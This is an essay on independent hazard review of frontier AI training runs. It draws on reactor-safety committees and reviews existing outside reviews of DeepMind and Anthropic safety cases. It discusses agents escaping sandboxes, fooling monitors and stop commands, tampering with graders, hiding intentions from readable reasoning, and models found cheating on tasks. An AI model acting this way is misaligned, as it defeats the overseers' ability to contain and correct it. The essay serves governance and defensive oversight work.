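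An STPA can't be more complete than the control structure diagram it is based on, and no method guarantees a complete list of hazards. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company's internal coding agent. They acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw different control structures from the same sources and find different hazards. Reviewers could therefore sketch the control structure themselves before they open the developer's version. Even public documents can reveal gaps. When Carlucci and colleagues combined companies' published frameworks with other public sources, they found a named role with authority to expand a deployment but none with authority to pause or restrict one, although someone inside the companies may have that authority.

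The method also leaves some matters out. Barrett and colleagues limit their framework to a simple control loop in normal operation, and have not fully addressed systems with several agents or AI that modifies its own training. They do not try to address alignment, or whether anyone should train a more capable model. An STPA can help a developer build a working stop command, but it won't predict whether eight weeks of training will produce an agent that tries to avoid the alarm.

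The effort required is another obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than developers fear. Mylius cites a Google trial in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But five months is much longer than an eight-week run. Language models can draft parts of an analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such drafting tools and identifies hazards including unlogged model calls and doctored system descriptions that steer the analysis. If the invented developer drafted its analysis this way, reviewers should ask for the logs and ask whether the drafting model is related to the one under review.

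### Why safeguards cannot simply be multiplied

Most submissions will list several safeguards, and multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the hypothetical sandbox fails to contain 1 escape attempt in 100, and the monitor misses 1 in 100. If the two fail independently, an agent gets out unnoticed in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of attempts, or 1 in 10,000. The rate is higher if the monitor is more likely to fail when the sandbox has failed.

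Now suppose that one engineer wrote a single list of approved internet addresses, which both the sandbox's firewall and the monitor use. A wrong entry opens the route and also silences the alarm. Reliability engineers often handle such cases with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from a cause that disables all the layers at once. If each layer fails with probability p, the probability that two layers fail together is approximately

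βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.001 and the independent part is 0.009², or 0.000081. The sum is 0.001081, about 1 in 925, which is nearly eleven times the 0.0001 that simple multiplication gives. The table shows how the result changes with β and with the addition of a third layer that has the same failure rate.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two layers fail together | Three layers fail together |
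|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,904 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

If a tenth of failures have a common cause, adding a third layer barely reduces the chance that every layer fails. Halving both layers' failure rates would help more, cutting the chance that both fail to about 1 in 1,920, but reducing the shared fraction to 1% would help most. For the invented run, that could mean giving the monitor a separate address list written by someone else.

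Carlucci and colleagues describe how a common cause of failure could develop gradually. In their model of an AI company, one set of policies governs the agent's permissions, the developers' coding standards, code review and the monitor's alarm thresholds. Over weeks and months, staff grant exceptions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The same pressure to work faster weakens every safeguard, so a problem that gets past one is more likely to get past the others.

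The 10% is illustrative, and a developer would need evidence for its own value of β. The model also treats failures as chance events. An agent that learns to look for routes that raise no alarm would make joint failures more common, and even 1 in 925 could then be too optimistic.

### The dispute over numerical estimates

Even the figure of 1 in 100 for a single layer needs evidence. If testers simulate 50 escapes and the monitor catches them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. They would need about 300 catches in a row to support a claim of 1 in 100, and real escapes may not resemble simulated ones.

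Researchers disagree about whether developers should attempt such figures for AI's gravest risks. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers should combine scenarios, which trace how a hazard leads to harm, with estimates of each scenario's likelihood and severity. They argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. They also reject capability scores as a substitute. An agent's score on hacking exercises is only one input to a risk estimate, which also depends on who would use the agent and against what targets.

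Campos and colleagues would begin with a risk tolerance, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. US aviation rules are far stricter, allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The developer would then convert the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for the danger and one for the safeguard. In the invented run, a pair might require every stop drill to finish within a minute once a checkpoint succeeds at a fifth of its sandbox-escape exercises. If the safeguard could not reach its threshold, development would stop until it could.

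*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds that numerical predictions help developers learn. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from some kind of crime by ten and yearly figures show no change, something in the model is probably wrong. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This argument is good for frequent harms but weaker for rare disasters, since nobody could check an estimate of one event in ten million years against yearly figures.

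Current practice falls short of these proposals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 10% on the criterion of expressing risk tolerance partly in numbers and 0% on expressing it fully in numbers.

Carlucci and colleagues think numerical modelling fails at every stage for loss of control, by which they mean that people can no longer reliably limit, reverse or halt what AI does in time to prevent serious harm. Nobody has an established way to divide such an event into steps with probabilities, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of models' inclinations are immature. They decline even to rank the hazards they found, because a ranking based on public documents would look more reliable than it is. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), analysts struggle even to say what a biological weapon designed with AI's help would look like, let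 alone estimate how probable it is or how much damage it would do. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

The two sides are connected and partly agree. The research organisation SaferAI employs most of the researchers behind the papers by Touzet and Campos, and also one of Carlucci's co-authors. Carlucci and colleagues accept numerical modelling for cyberattacks, where security researchers have a standard breakdown of attack steps and decades of data. Touzet and colleagues accept that some risks allow only descriptive categories. Most of the disagreement therefore concerns events without precedent.

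*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) also tries to make that case measurable. It divides loss of control into misaligned motives, the capability to cause harm and the evasion of monitoring, then divides these into 13 aspects, each with a test. Such tests could help reviewers compare one checkpoint with the next. But without past disasters, it is difficult to establish how a behaviour score relates to the probability of disaster.

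A review body need not require probabilities for every hazard, or rule them out. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Ziosi and colleagues report, lets developers express risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words, numbers or a mixture. It is more important to the reviewer that the developer states the basis for the estimate. Some requirements need no probability. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they compared, including nuclear power and finance, combine probabilistic estimates with firm requirements. For example, an AI developer could require that the stop command work even if the scheduler has crashed, which an engineer can check in an afternoon.

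### How AI safety cases depart from established practice

A developer could complete all ten parts of the submission too late to affect the design. Feakins and colleagues have a similar main complaint about AI safety cases, which they argue have drifted away from the practice that inspired them. In established practice, a safety case accompanies a system from development to retirement. The AI literature focuses instead on whether a finished model is safe to deploy, often citing as evidence that tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because none crashed in testing. For AI, they want the safety case to cover decisions about training methods and about new architectures that make a model's reasoning harder to read.

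Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers can't justify safety cases by pointing to their use in safety-critical industries if they leave out the techniques those industries rely on. They also find errors in how safety cases are constructed. One example uses evidence to support a claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They also worry about "paper safety", in which a document merely approves what a company has already decided. External review is one protection against this, and a Google DeepMind safety case has already had one.

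The complaint about timing applies to much of the early literature, although Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system. OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement-learning runs now address part of the complaint, but they cover only one stage. Feakins and colleagues object to separate safety cases for separate stages because decisions made at one stage affect the others.

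Their comparison of texts can show that AI safety cases differ from older ones, but not that a case covering the whole life of a model would make the model safer. Ziosi and colleagues doubt whether safety cases suit frontier AI at all. Engineers designed them for mature systems, and they are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model.

The hazard log probably transfers to AI more easily than the full safety case. Feakins and colleagues describe it as a record of the hazards an organisation must deal with and can link to specific actions. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. In the invented run, the entry for the containment alarm would open before week one, with the design of the stop command and a date for the first night-time drill. By the gate at the end of week four, it should contain the drill results.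 The safety case for release would later need to include an explanation of any drill in which the agents kept running.

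## How would a standing body conduct the review?

A review body for AI could learn from the methods and difficulties of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which reviews the hazards of US nuclear reactors at the design stage. Its members examine the preliminary safety analysis report for a proposed reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must receive the committee's own report before it issues a construction permit. Critics have complained that the committee is slow and repeats earlier work, and since 2025 the government has cut its remit.

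### A committee with a statutory duty

Congress wrote the committee into law in 1957 because officials had tried to keep one of its reports private. In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build Fermi-1, a fast breeder reactor far more complex than earlier proposals, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. According to Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023), the committee advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, that there was too little information to be sure the reactor would not endanger the public. The commission granted a conditional permit anyway. It refused to give the report to the state of Michigan, and would show it to its overseers in Congress only in confidence. The 1957 law also required publication of the committee's reports on licensing cases.

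*Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023) sets out the present statute. The committee must review every application for a power reactor's construction permit, and review the project again when the owner applies for an operating licence. It has at most 15 members, whom the NRC appoints for four-year terms and pays by the day. ACRS's *Summary Report and Certified Minutes* (2026) for April lists nine members, one consultant and 15 of the committee's own staff as attendees. Members can concentrate on the design as a whole and on its unfamiliar parts because the NRC's staff separately checks the application against the regulations, chapter by chapter.

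Reviews before construction have changed designs. The committee's 1964 report on the Connecticut Yankee plant was the first to call for a study of what would happen if a control rod shot out of the core, and manufacturers later altered large reactors to limit the danger. In 1966, after the committee raised concerns about a melting core, General Electric proposed an additional core-flooding system for its Dresden-3 reactor. Both examples come from the Nuclear News article by Hossein Nourbakhsh, who works on the committee's staff and may have chosen favourable cases.

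### Clinch River, from first engagement to letter

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, plans to build a 300-megawatt reactor designed by GE Vernova Hitachi at Clinch River, Tennessee. Water circulates through the core by natural convection, without pumps, so the reactor has fewer parts that can fail. But engineers have few earlier reactors of this kind to learn from.

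The committee knew parts of the design long before TVA applied in May 2025, because in 2020 and 2021 it had reviewed the manufacturer's separate reports on how to isolate the reactor vessel, control the nuclear reaction and contain radioactive material. ACRS's *Summary Report* (2025) shows that by July one member, Craig Harrington, was reporting to his colleagues on the application's progress. A subcommittee took up the project on 20 August. In February 2026 it held a closed session on the novel aspects of the application and the plan for reviewing them, and on 7 April TVA presented those aspects to the subcommittee. The full committee completed the review on 3 and 4 June, and its chairman signed a public letter to the NRC on 20 June.

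ACRS's letter *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2026) includes the questions that guided the review. They follow three basic safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat and retaining radioactive material. For example, members asked how TVA had validated the reliability it assumed for cooling systems that work without pumps.

One discussion concerned the isolation condensers, three sets of equipment that carry heat away after operators cut the reactor off from its turbine. TVA's design separates them in several ways, so a single fault is unlikely to disable all three. But members pointed to the Fukushima accident, where an interaction that nobody had examined disabled an entire isolation condenser system. At the April meeting, TVA said its operating-licence application would describe how the plant would cope if all three sets failed.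 TVA also explained a mechanical interlock that members could not have learned about from its preliminary report, and promised to describe it in the final one.

The committee found the preliminary report complete enough for this stage and supported the permit. It also listed matters to address at the operating-licence stage and during the first start-up. Tests need to confirm that natural circulation is stable at low power and that the condensers perform as expected. A new form of steel-and-concrete construction needs further review once TVA can supply more detail.

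Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) reports that the NRC approved the permit in September, 14 months after it began its review and four months ahead of schedule. Nuclear News' *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (2026) puts the NRC staff's work at about 16,500 hours, compared with an earlier estimate of 25,000. But Clinch River was a favourable case, because the site already had an early permit, the application was detailed, and the manufacturer had used proven components where it could. The review is little evidence of how the committee would handle a poor application at the same speed.

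### Complaints about delay, and a narrower remit

Emche and colleagues interviewed more than 35 people, including current and former committee members, former NRC commissioners and former NRC staff. Interviewees overwhelmingly thought the committee could be valuable, and all wanted it to modernise. Some complained that it spent time on familiar technology and that individual members pursued questions out of personal curiosity. Applicants pay for the hours NRC staff spend preparing for its meetings. Emche and colleagues recommended merging duplicate meetings of the subcommittees and the full committee.

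Their publisher, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, wants rapid deployment of new reactors, so it clearly has an interest in shorter reviews. But one co-author, the former commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield, also defended the committee before Congress. In EIN Presswire's *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform*, he recalls asking it for second opinions on difficult technical issues and finding them valuable.

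In *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency*, another Alliance paper, Finan (2025) estimates that legal, management and ACRS reviews have at times taken about a third of the schedule for a safety evaluation, but she does not give the committee's share separately. The NRC has since planned to run these reviews in parallel instead of one after another, which she credits with cutting up to eight months from projected schedules. This suggests that much of the delay came from doing the reviews in sequence rather than from the committee's questions.

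In May 2025 President Trump also ordered the NRC, through Executive Order 14300, to reduce the committee's functions to the legal minimum and focus its reviews on "unique, novel, and noteworthy" issues. The committee stopped initiating reviews itself and dropped five planned reviews of licence renewals. It also compressed seven planned meetings on a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, into three. In July 2025 Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told the committee he was dismayed and urged its members to alert the commissioners if they ever lacked the time to consider a design properly. He also objected that they would now discuss draft safety rules with NRC staff in private, after 50 years of doing so in public.

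The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule that would write the narrower remit into the NRC's regulations from February 2027, unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December. The committee's chairman has welcomed the rule. *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives has also passed a bill to change the committee's role. A supporter quoted in EIN Presswire's *Energy Subcommittee Advances Six Bills to Support Safe and Reliable Nuclear Power* said the bill would focus the committee on novel, safety-significant design issues that it has not already acted on.

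The NRC's rule excludes emergency planning outside the plant from the committee's reviews as tangential to a reactor's safety. In 1966 the committee pressed the Atomic Energy Commission to study emergency plans, which eventually led to federal requirements for them. A narrow scope can prevent repetition, but under this rule the committee might not have been able to press for that study.

### The committee's own lessons

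In a March 2026 letter to the NRC about lessons from recent reviews, the committee says that it now starts shortly after the NRC accepts an application, and works alongside the agency's staff without waiting for their evaluation (ACRS, 2026). Members first identify the unfamiliar aspects of the design. They then work down from the basic safety functions to the systems that perform them, and separately examine any new fuel, coolant or material. The committee says that it has completed recent reviews on time or early. This is the committee's own assessment, made while it was under orders to be quick, and the letter offers no evidence on whether shorter reviews miss more problems.

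The committee found that applications vary greatly in technical detail. Some applicants leave their hazard and accident analyses in supporting documents, so reviewers see conclusions without the reasons for them. Others submit early reports consisting mainly of concepts and plans, which can look like progress but take up reviewers' time. Some have changed or deleted standard design criteria without enough justification. The committee praised the simple practice of marking up a safety report to show changes since the previous version.

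The committee attached comments by one member, Robert Martin, to the letter without endorsing them. He had noticed that applicants differ in how they treat unlikely events between the first hazard analysis and the final risk calculation. He wants applicants to make any exclusions during the hazard analysis and give a technical reason for each, rather than let a numerical cut-off remove events later. The same problem could arise in AI. If the invented developer listed 19 hazards but estimated the risk of only 12, reviewers should be able to find a reason for each of the seven exclusions.

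### From submission to written questions

A review of the invented eight-week run could begin four weeks before the run starts, while engineers are still building the sandbox. On the first day of the review, the developer would submit its hazard analysis, and two of the review body's staff would check that all ten parts and the supporting documents were included. They would not judge the analysis's quality yet. If the developer had left out the test plan for the stop command, the review period would not start until the plan arrived.

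The same two people would then decide how closely the panel should examine each part. On the committee, for example, one member reads each technical report it receives and recommends whether to review it. ACRS's *Summary Report and Certified Minutes* (2026) for February records that members chose to review a chromium coating for fuel rods because it was the first such product to reach them and could matter for safety. They declined to review a report on steel-and-concrete building modules because they had already seen several similar designs. In April they postponed three reports from the reactor company Oklo until more design information was available.

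Finan would reserve full committee reviews for topics that are both novel and significant for risk. That rule would work badly for AI, because ordinary technology can be dangerous in a new setting. A package server is familiar to any software engineer, but the hypothetical agent might use it to escape. Either severity or novelty alone should therefore justify some attention.

| Invented triage rule | Familiar from an earlier review | New |
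|---|---|---|
| Could lead to severe harm | Test whether the earlier answer still holds | Full review |
| Could lead only to limited harm | Accept the developer's analysis unless something has changed | One or two written questions |

The body could not choose which hazards to review based on the developer's severity ratings alone, because an optimistic rating would exempt a hazard from review. Its staff would need the power to raise a rating, with a short written reason.

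The review panel would have six members, two outside experts and four permanent staff: a lead reviewer and one specialist each in network security, reinforcement learning and system safety. At first, they would receive only the system description and the intended use. Each member would spend a day alone writing a list of hazards, and the panel would spend a second day combining the lists. The two staff members who handled the completeness check would stay off the panel because they would already have seen the developer's list. A person who reads a finished list first may check its entries carefully without looking for hazards it omits.

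If the panel identified a hazard that was missing from the developer's list, it would first ask the developer why, and record a finding only if the answer was inadequate. For example, the list might not mention that employees could copy a promising checkpoint to a computer outside the sandbox. The developer might have overlooked this hazard, rejected it for a good reason, or blocked such copying in a way that the system description didn't explain. Reviewers would also learn from hazards that only the developer had listed, since these could show that the reviewers had misunderstood the system.

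Every written question would name the hazard it concerned. Emche and colleagues suggest something similar for the ACRS, whose members would briefly explain the safety concern behind a question. This would discourage questions asked out of curiosity, and would help the developer give a useful answer. For the invented run, the panel might ask:

- Which outside addresses can the package server contact, and who can change that list?
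- What happens to programs the agent has already started when the scheduler receives a stop command?
- Has anybody run the grader on solutions that tamper with the tests?

If an answer contained something that belonged in the hazard analysis, the developer would add it there, as TVA promised to do with its interlock. Otherwise the next team to use the document would have to ask the same question.

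### From the site visit to the developer's reply

Four of the reviewers would then spend two days at the developer's offices. They could try to send a request to an outside computer through the package server, give the grader 20 solutions that tamper with tests, and watch a stop drill at night. They could also ask the on-call engineer, without a manager present, whether she believed she could stop the run alone. If she said she would phone the research lead first, the delay in the causal scenario would exist in practice, regardless of the written procedure.

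Back at their own offices, the panel would write its findings and grade them by when the developer needed to act.

| Grade | When the panel would use it | Invented finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1: before the run starts | The hazard could cause serious harm as soon as agents begin work | The package server forwards requests to outside addresses |
| 2: by a named gate | The hazard cannot cause serious harm before that gate | Nobody has shown how staff would trace the agent's code after internal use begins |
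| 3: for the record | The fault weakens the analysis but does not affect a present decision | A likelihood estimate has no named author or basis |

Each finding would describe the gap and the evidence that would close it. Reviewers should usually leave the choice of remedy to the developer's engineers, who know the system better. If reviewers designed a new firewall themselves, for example, they would later have to judge their own work.

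The developer would then have two days to check the draft for factual errors and mark trade secrets or security details. It could point out that the reviewers had misread a network diagram, for example, but could not ask for a lower grade because the finding was embarrassing. The body would keep the draft and a record of every requested change, so an auditor could later see whether the developer had used the factual check to negotiate.

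The panel would publish its letter before week one. In it, the panel would state its findings, what it had examined and what it had run out of time to examine, which would address part of Lyman's concern about imposed schedules. Any member could attach a signed dissent, as Martin attached his comments. If one outside expert thought the monitor would miss slow leaks of data and the other five reviewers disagreed, readers would see both arguments.

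The body could not publish everything. For a reactor planned at Long Mott, Texas, the company X-energy agreed to present its general design to an ACRS subcommittee in open session and its novel features in a closed one, because those features are proprietary. The public therefore cannot hear the discussion of the features that most need examination. An AI developer could likewise ask to discuss its training methods in closed session, and a detailed account of a hole in a sandbox could help an attacker. The body could put such details in a confidential annex and still publish the number and grade of the findings in it.

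Finally, the developer would publicly accept or dispute each finding, with reasons. Accepted findings would become tracked commitments with dates and owners. The ACRS asked for no formal response to its Clinch River letter, but it does examine replies to other letters. In July 2025 it took no further action on one reply from NRC staff and decided to discuss another, about a reactor's shutdown system, at a later meeting. A reply matters more in AI because no permit decision would follow to show whether anyone had considered the findings.

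### An illustrative timetable

The timetable below is invented and covers 20 working days.

| Working days | Step | People | Reviewer-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Completeness check and triage | 2 staff outside the panel | 4 |
| 3–4 | Panel's own hazard list | 6 | 12 |
| 5–7 | Comparison with the developer's list, written questions | 6 | 18 |
| 8–10 | Developer answers, reviewers plan the visit | 2 | 6 |
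| 11–12 | On-site examination | 4 | 8 |
| 13–15 | Drafting and grading of findings | 4 | 12 |
| 16–17 | Developer's factual check, corrections | 2 | 4 |
| 18 | Panel adopts and publishes the letter, with any dissents | 6 | 6 |
| 19–20 | Developer's reply, which the lead reviewer reads | 1 | 2 |
| | **Total** | | **72** |

At eight hours a day, 72 reviewer-days are 576 hours, about one twenty-ninth of the time NRC staff expected to spend on Clinch River. The comparison is rough, because a reactor application covers far more than an eight-week training run. Records from the outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case would be a better check on the estimate. If five developers each began a substantial run every two months, the body would conduct 30 reviews a year. These would take 2,160 reviewer-days, or the full working time of about 11 people at 200 days each, not counting management,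 staff training or research.

Shorter reviews could reduce that load. If a second run used the same sandbox and stop command, reviewers could work from a marked-up copy and examine only the changes. Finan recommends such "delta-only" reviews for reactors that closely copy an approved design. An AI panel would also have to check whether a more capable agent had made an unchanged safeguard inadequate.

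The timetable has no slack, so if the developer took eight days to answer the questions instead of three, the reviewers would have to shorten the site visit or publish a week late. Emche and colleagues propose a hard deadline for documents before ACRS meetings, and would allow the meeting to be postponed if NRC staff missed it. An AI review body could adopt the same rule, so that a developer could not shorten its review by sending documents late.

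### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Reactor reviewers can often say exactly what they don't know. At Clinch River they had established theory, decades of data from reactors with pumps, and a specific gap in the data on natural circulation that a start-up test could fill. Reviewers have no theory that predicts what an agent will learn in eight weeks of reinforcement learning. The closest nuclear parallel is the committee's early work, when, as Emche and colleagues put it, "virtually everything was novel". The committee concluded that it had too little information to be confident that Fermi-1 was safe. An AI panel should be free to publish the same conclusion about a training run without having to recommend for or against it.

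The committee can also compare an application with established design criteria, and can object when somebody deletes one. An AI panel has no accepted criteria for a sandbox or a grader, so two panels might rate the same fault differently. Published letters could reduce this problem over time, though the first AI reviews would have no earlier cases to rely on. In the 1960s, when nuclear regulations were still taking shape, the committee's reviews of individual plants led to many new safety requirements.

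NRC staff also examine the application in detail, so an ACRS letter is a second opinion, and the NRC makes the licensing decision. An AI review body might provide the only independent review of a hazard analysis, and it would have 20 working days to do so. It could only advise the people in charge unless a law or contract gave it the power to stop a run.

Deferring a question is also safer for a reactor than for the invented agent. TVA needs a separate operating licence before it loads fuel, so an open question about cooling cannot lead to a meltdown during construction. The agent would begin acting in its sandbox on the first day of training, so the panel could defer a question about releasing the finished agent until week four or later, but not a question about containment.

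Reactor designs change slowly enough that the committee's 2020 review of vessel isolation is still useful in 2026, but an AI developer might rewrite its grader on day 15 of a 20-day review, after the site visit. The panel would then need a marked-up copy and time to repeat its tampering tests. If the plan kept changing, the developer would have to freeze it for the rest of the review. Otherwise, the panel would publish a letter about a run the developer no longer planned to carry out.

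## Does outside review find faults that developers missed?

The reactor safety committee's early reviews changed some designs, but AI has no comparable record. The outside reviews of AI published so far examined existing models or published documents, so they are only indirect evidence of whether review would help before a design is fixed. They also give some evidence of whether outsiders notice things that a developer's staff missed.

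### The review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case concluding that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. Between them they had experience of safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end.

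The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are specific doubts that would invalidate a step if true. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the scope and logic, built its own model of the system, and worked out four pathways to severe harm in detail. It also assessed DeepMind's evidence and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment.

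Much of what the reviewers found was missing information:

- DeepMind did not define "severe harm", and another of its papers left the threshold for society to decide. The reviewers had to choose their own: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
- There was no model of the assured system. "AI model" could mean the neural network alone, or the network with its tools, long-term memory and guardrails.
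- "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail.
- DeepMind had not published a hazard log, a structured risk assessment or the safety requirements that would follow from them, so the reviewers could not tell whether these existed.

The reviewers also challenged the argument itself. DeepMind reasoned that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short. DeepMind based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees, who it assumed cannot cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat modelling to support this premise, and called it an intuitive analogy.

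They offered two counter-examples in which nobody had to hide anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases a single change went through a privileged route, and ordinary controls failed to stop it.

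CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold. Both events were accidents, which the formal claim at the top of the safety case does not exclude. A defender of the case could reply that most of DeepMind's text concerns deliberate and covert harm, but DeepMind would still have to narrow the claim or find better support for the premise.

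The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the two abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind also expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but named no measurement that would show it no longer held. The reviewers objected that the company would meanwhile be working to improve some of the same abilities, because they make products more useful.

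It is harder to say how many of these faults DeepMind had missed, because the company had listed some defeaters itself and may have had unpublished documents. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to approve deployment or had written it as research. They praised the case as unusually explicit and thought its gaps reflected the state of the field. Their review gives good reason to think the published argument was too weak for a high-stakes decision, but it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

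The review took six people one day a week for thirteen weeks, or 78 reviewer-days, which is close to the 72 in the invented 20-day timetable. But Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent part of that time reconstructing hazards and system models that a cooperative developer could have supplied. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents, which is roughly what a completeness check does.

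The reviewers had already noted many of their later findings in their first individual readings, with the more experienced members spotting more. This suggests that experienced reviewers can find the obvious gaps within days. They never fully examined a few significant doubts from those readings, including whether the case should have considered what the model is inclined to do as well as what it can do. A shorter review would probably leave more such doubts unexamined.

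### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had much closer contact with the developer when it reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments that its models pose very little catastrophic risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1, acting on its own, might contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from its alignment tests, and answers to a checklist of assumptions. METR also interviewed one employee who had not seen the company's answers, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not verify some of Anthropic's figures, such as estimates of how much more computation had gone into one model than another.

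One of Anthropic's checklist answers indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, which turned out to be wrong, or at least too confident. METR ran no new test but asked for details, and Anthropic then investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction mattered because the report treated the model's readable reasoning as evidence that it had no hidden bad intentions, and pressure during training can make that reasoning less reliable. This is the clearest published example of an outside reviewer exposing something that an AI developer had overlooked.

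METR still thought the report placed too much confidence in readable reasoning, but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the models' abilities were limited. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic addressed many of these, so the published version lists fewer, with 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new.

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions and finished its updated review within three weeks. After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major reservations. It doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests would have caught every serious problem, since other testing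 had found clear misbehaviour such as cheating on tasks. It also saw too little evidence for an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

The 2025 argument relied on the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. METR noticed that the next year's report left out this assumption, and thought the new argument still needed it. A reviewer can find such an omission by comparing two versions of a document, without access to the model.

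METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) looked more closely at Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of Opus 4.6, a survey of 16 employees. The employees judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who thought the chance was 1% would give the same answer as one who thought it was 40%.

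Five employees initially gave a higher answer or one that did not fit. Anthropic contacted them for clarification, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's March review had repeated the mistake, stating that all five changed their answers to negative ones. METR (2026) published both the original review, which records the miscount, and an updated one written on the assumption that Anthropic will correct it, so readers can see what the review changed.

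METR found the evidence in this part of the report inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of its own test results and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A reviewer of a training plan would have no record of public use. If the invented developer's hazard analysis relied on a similar survey, the panel would have to ask for better evidence or state that it could not support the conclusion.

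None of the three reviews overturned Anthropic's assessment of the risk. That could mean the assessments were sound, or that METR lacked the means to show otherwise. Anthropic had agreed to take part, and it could veto publication of the 2026 reviews while the process was still a pilot. A company with more to hide might have refused to take part. The practice remains optional even at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, on the company's August 2026 risk report, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now demand an outside audit of these reports but had not asked for one.

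### Scores for published safety frameworks

Outsiders can also assess a company without its cooperation by reading what it publishes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best score any of the 12 received on each criterion would reach 54%.

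| Area of risk management | Median score | Best achieved across companies |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

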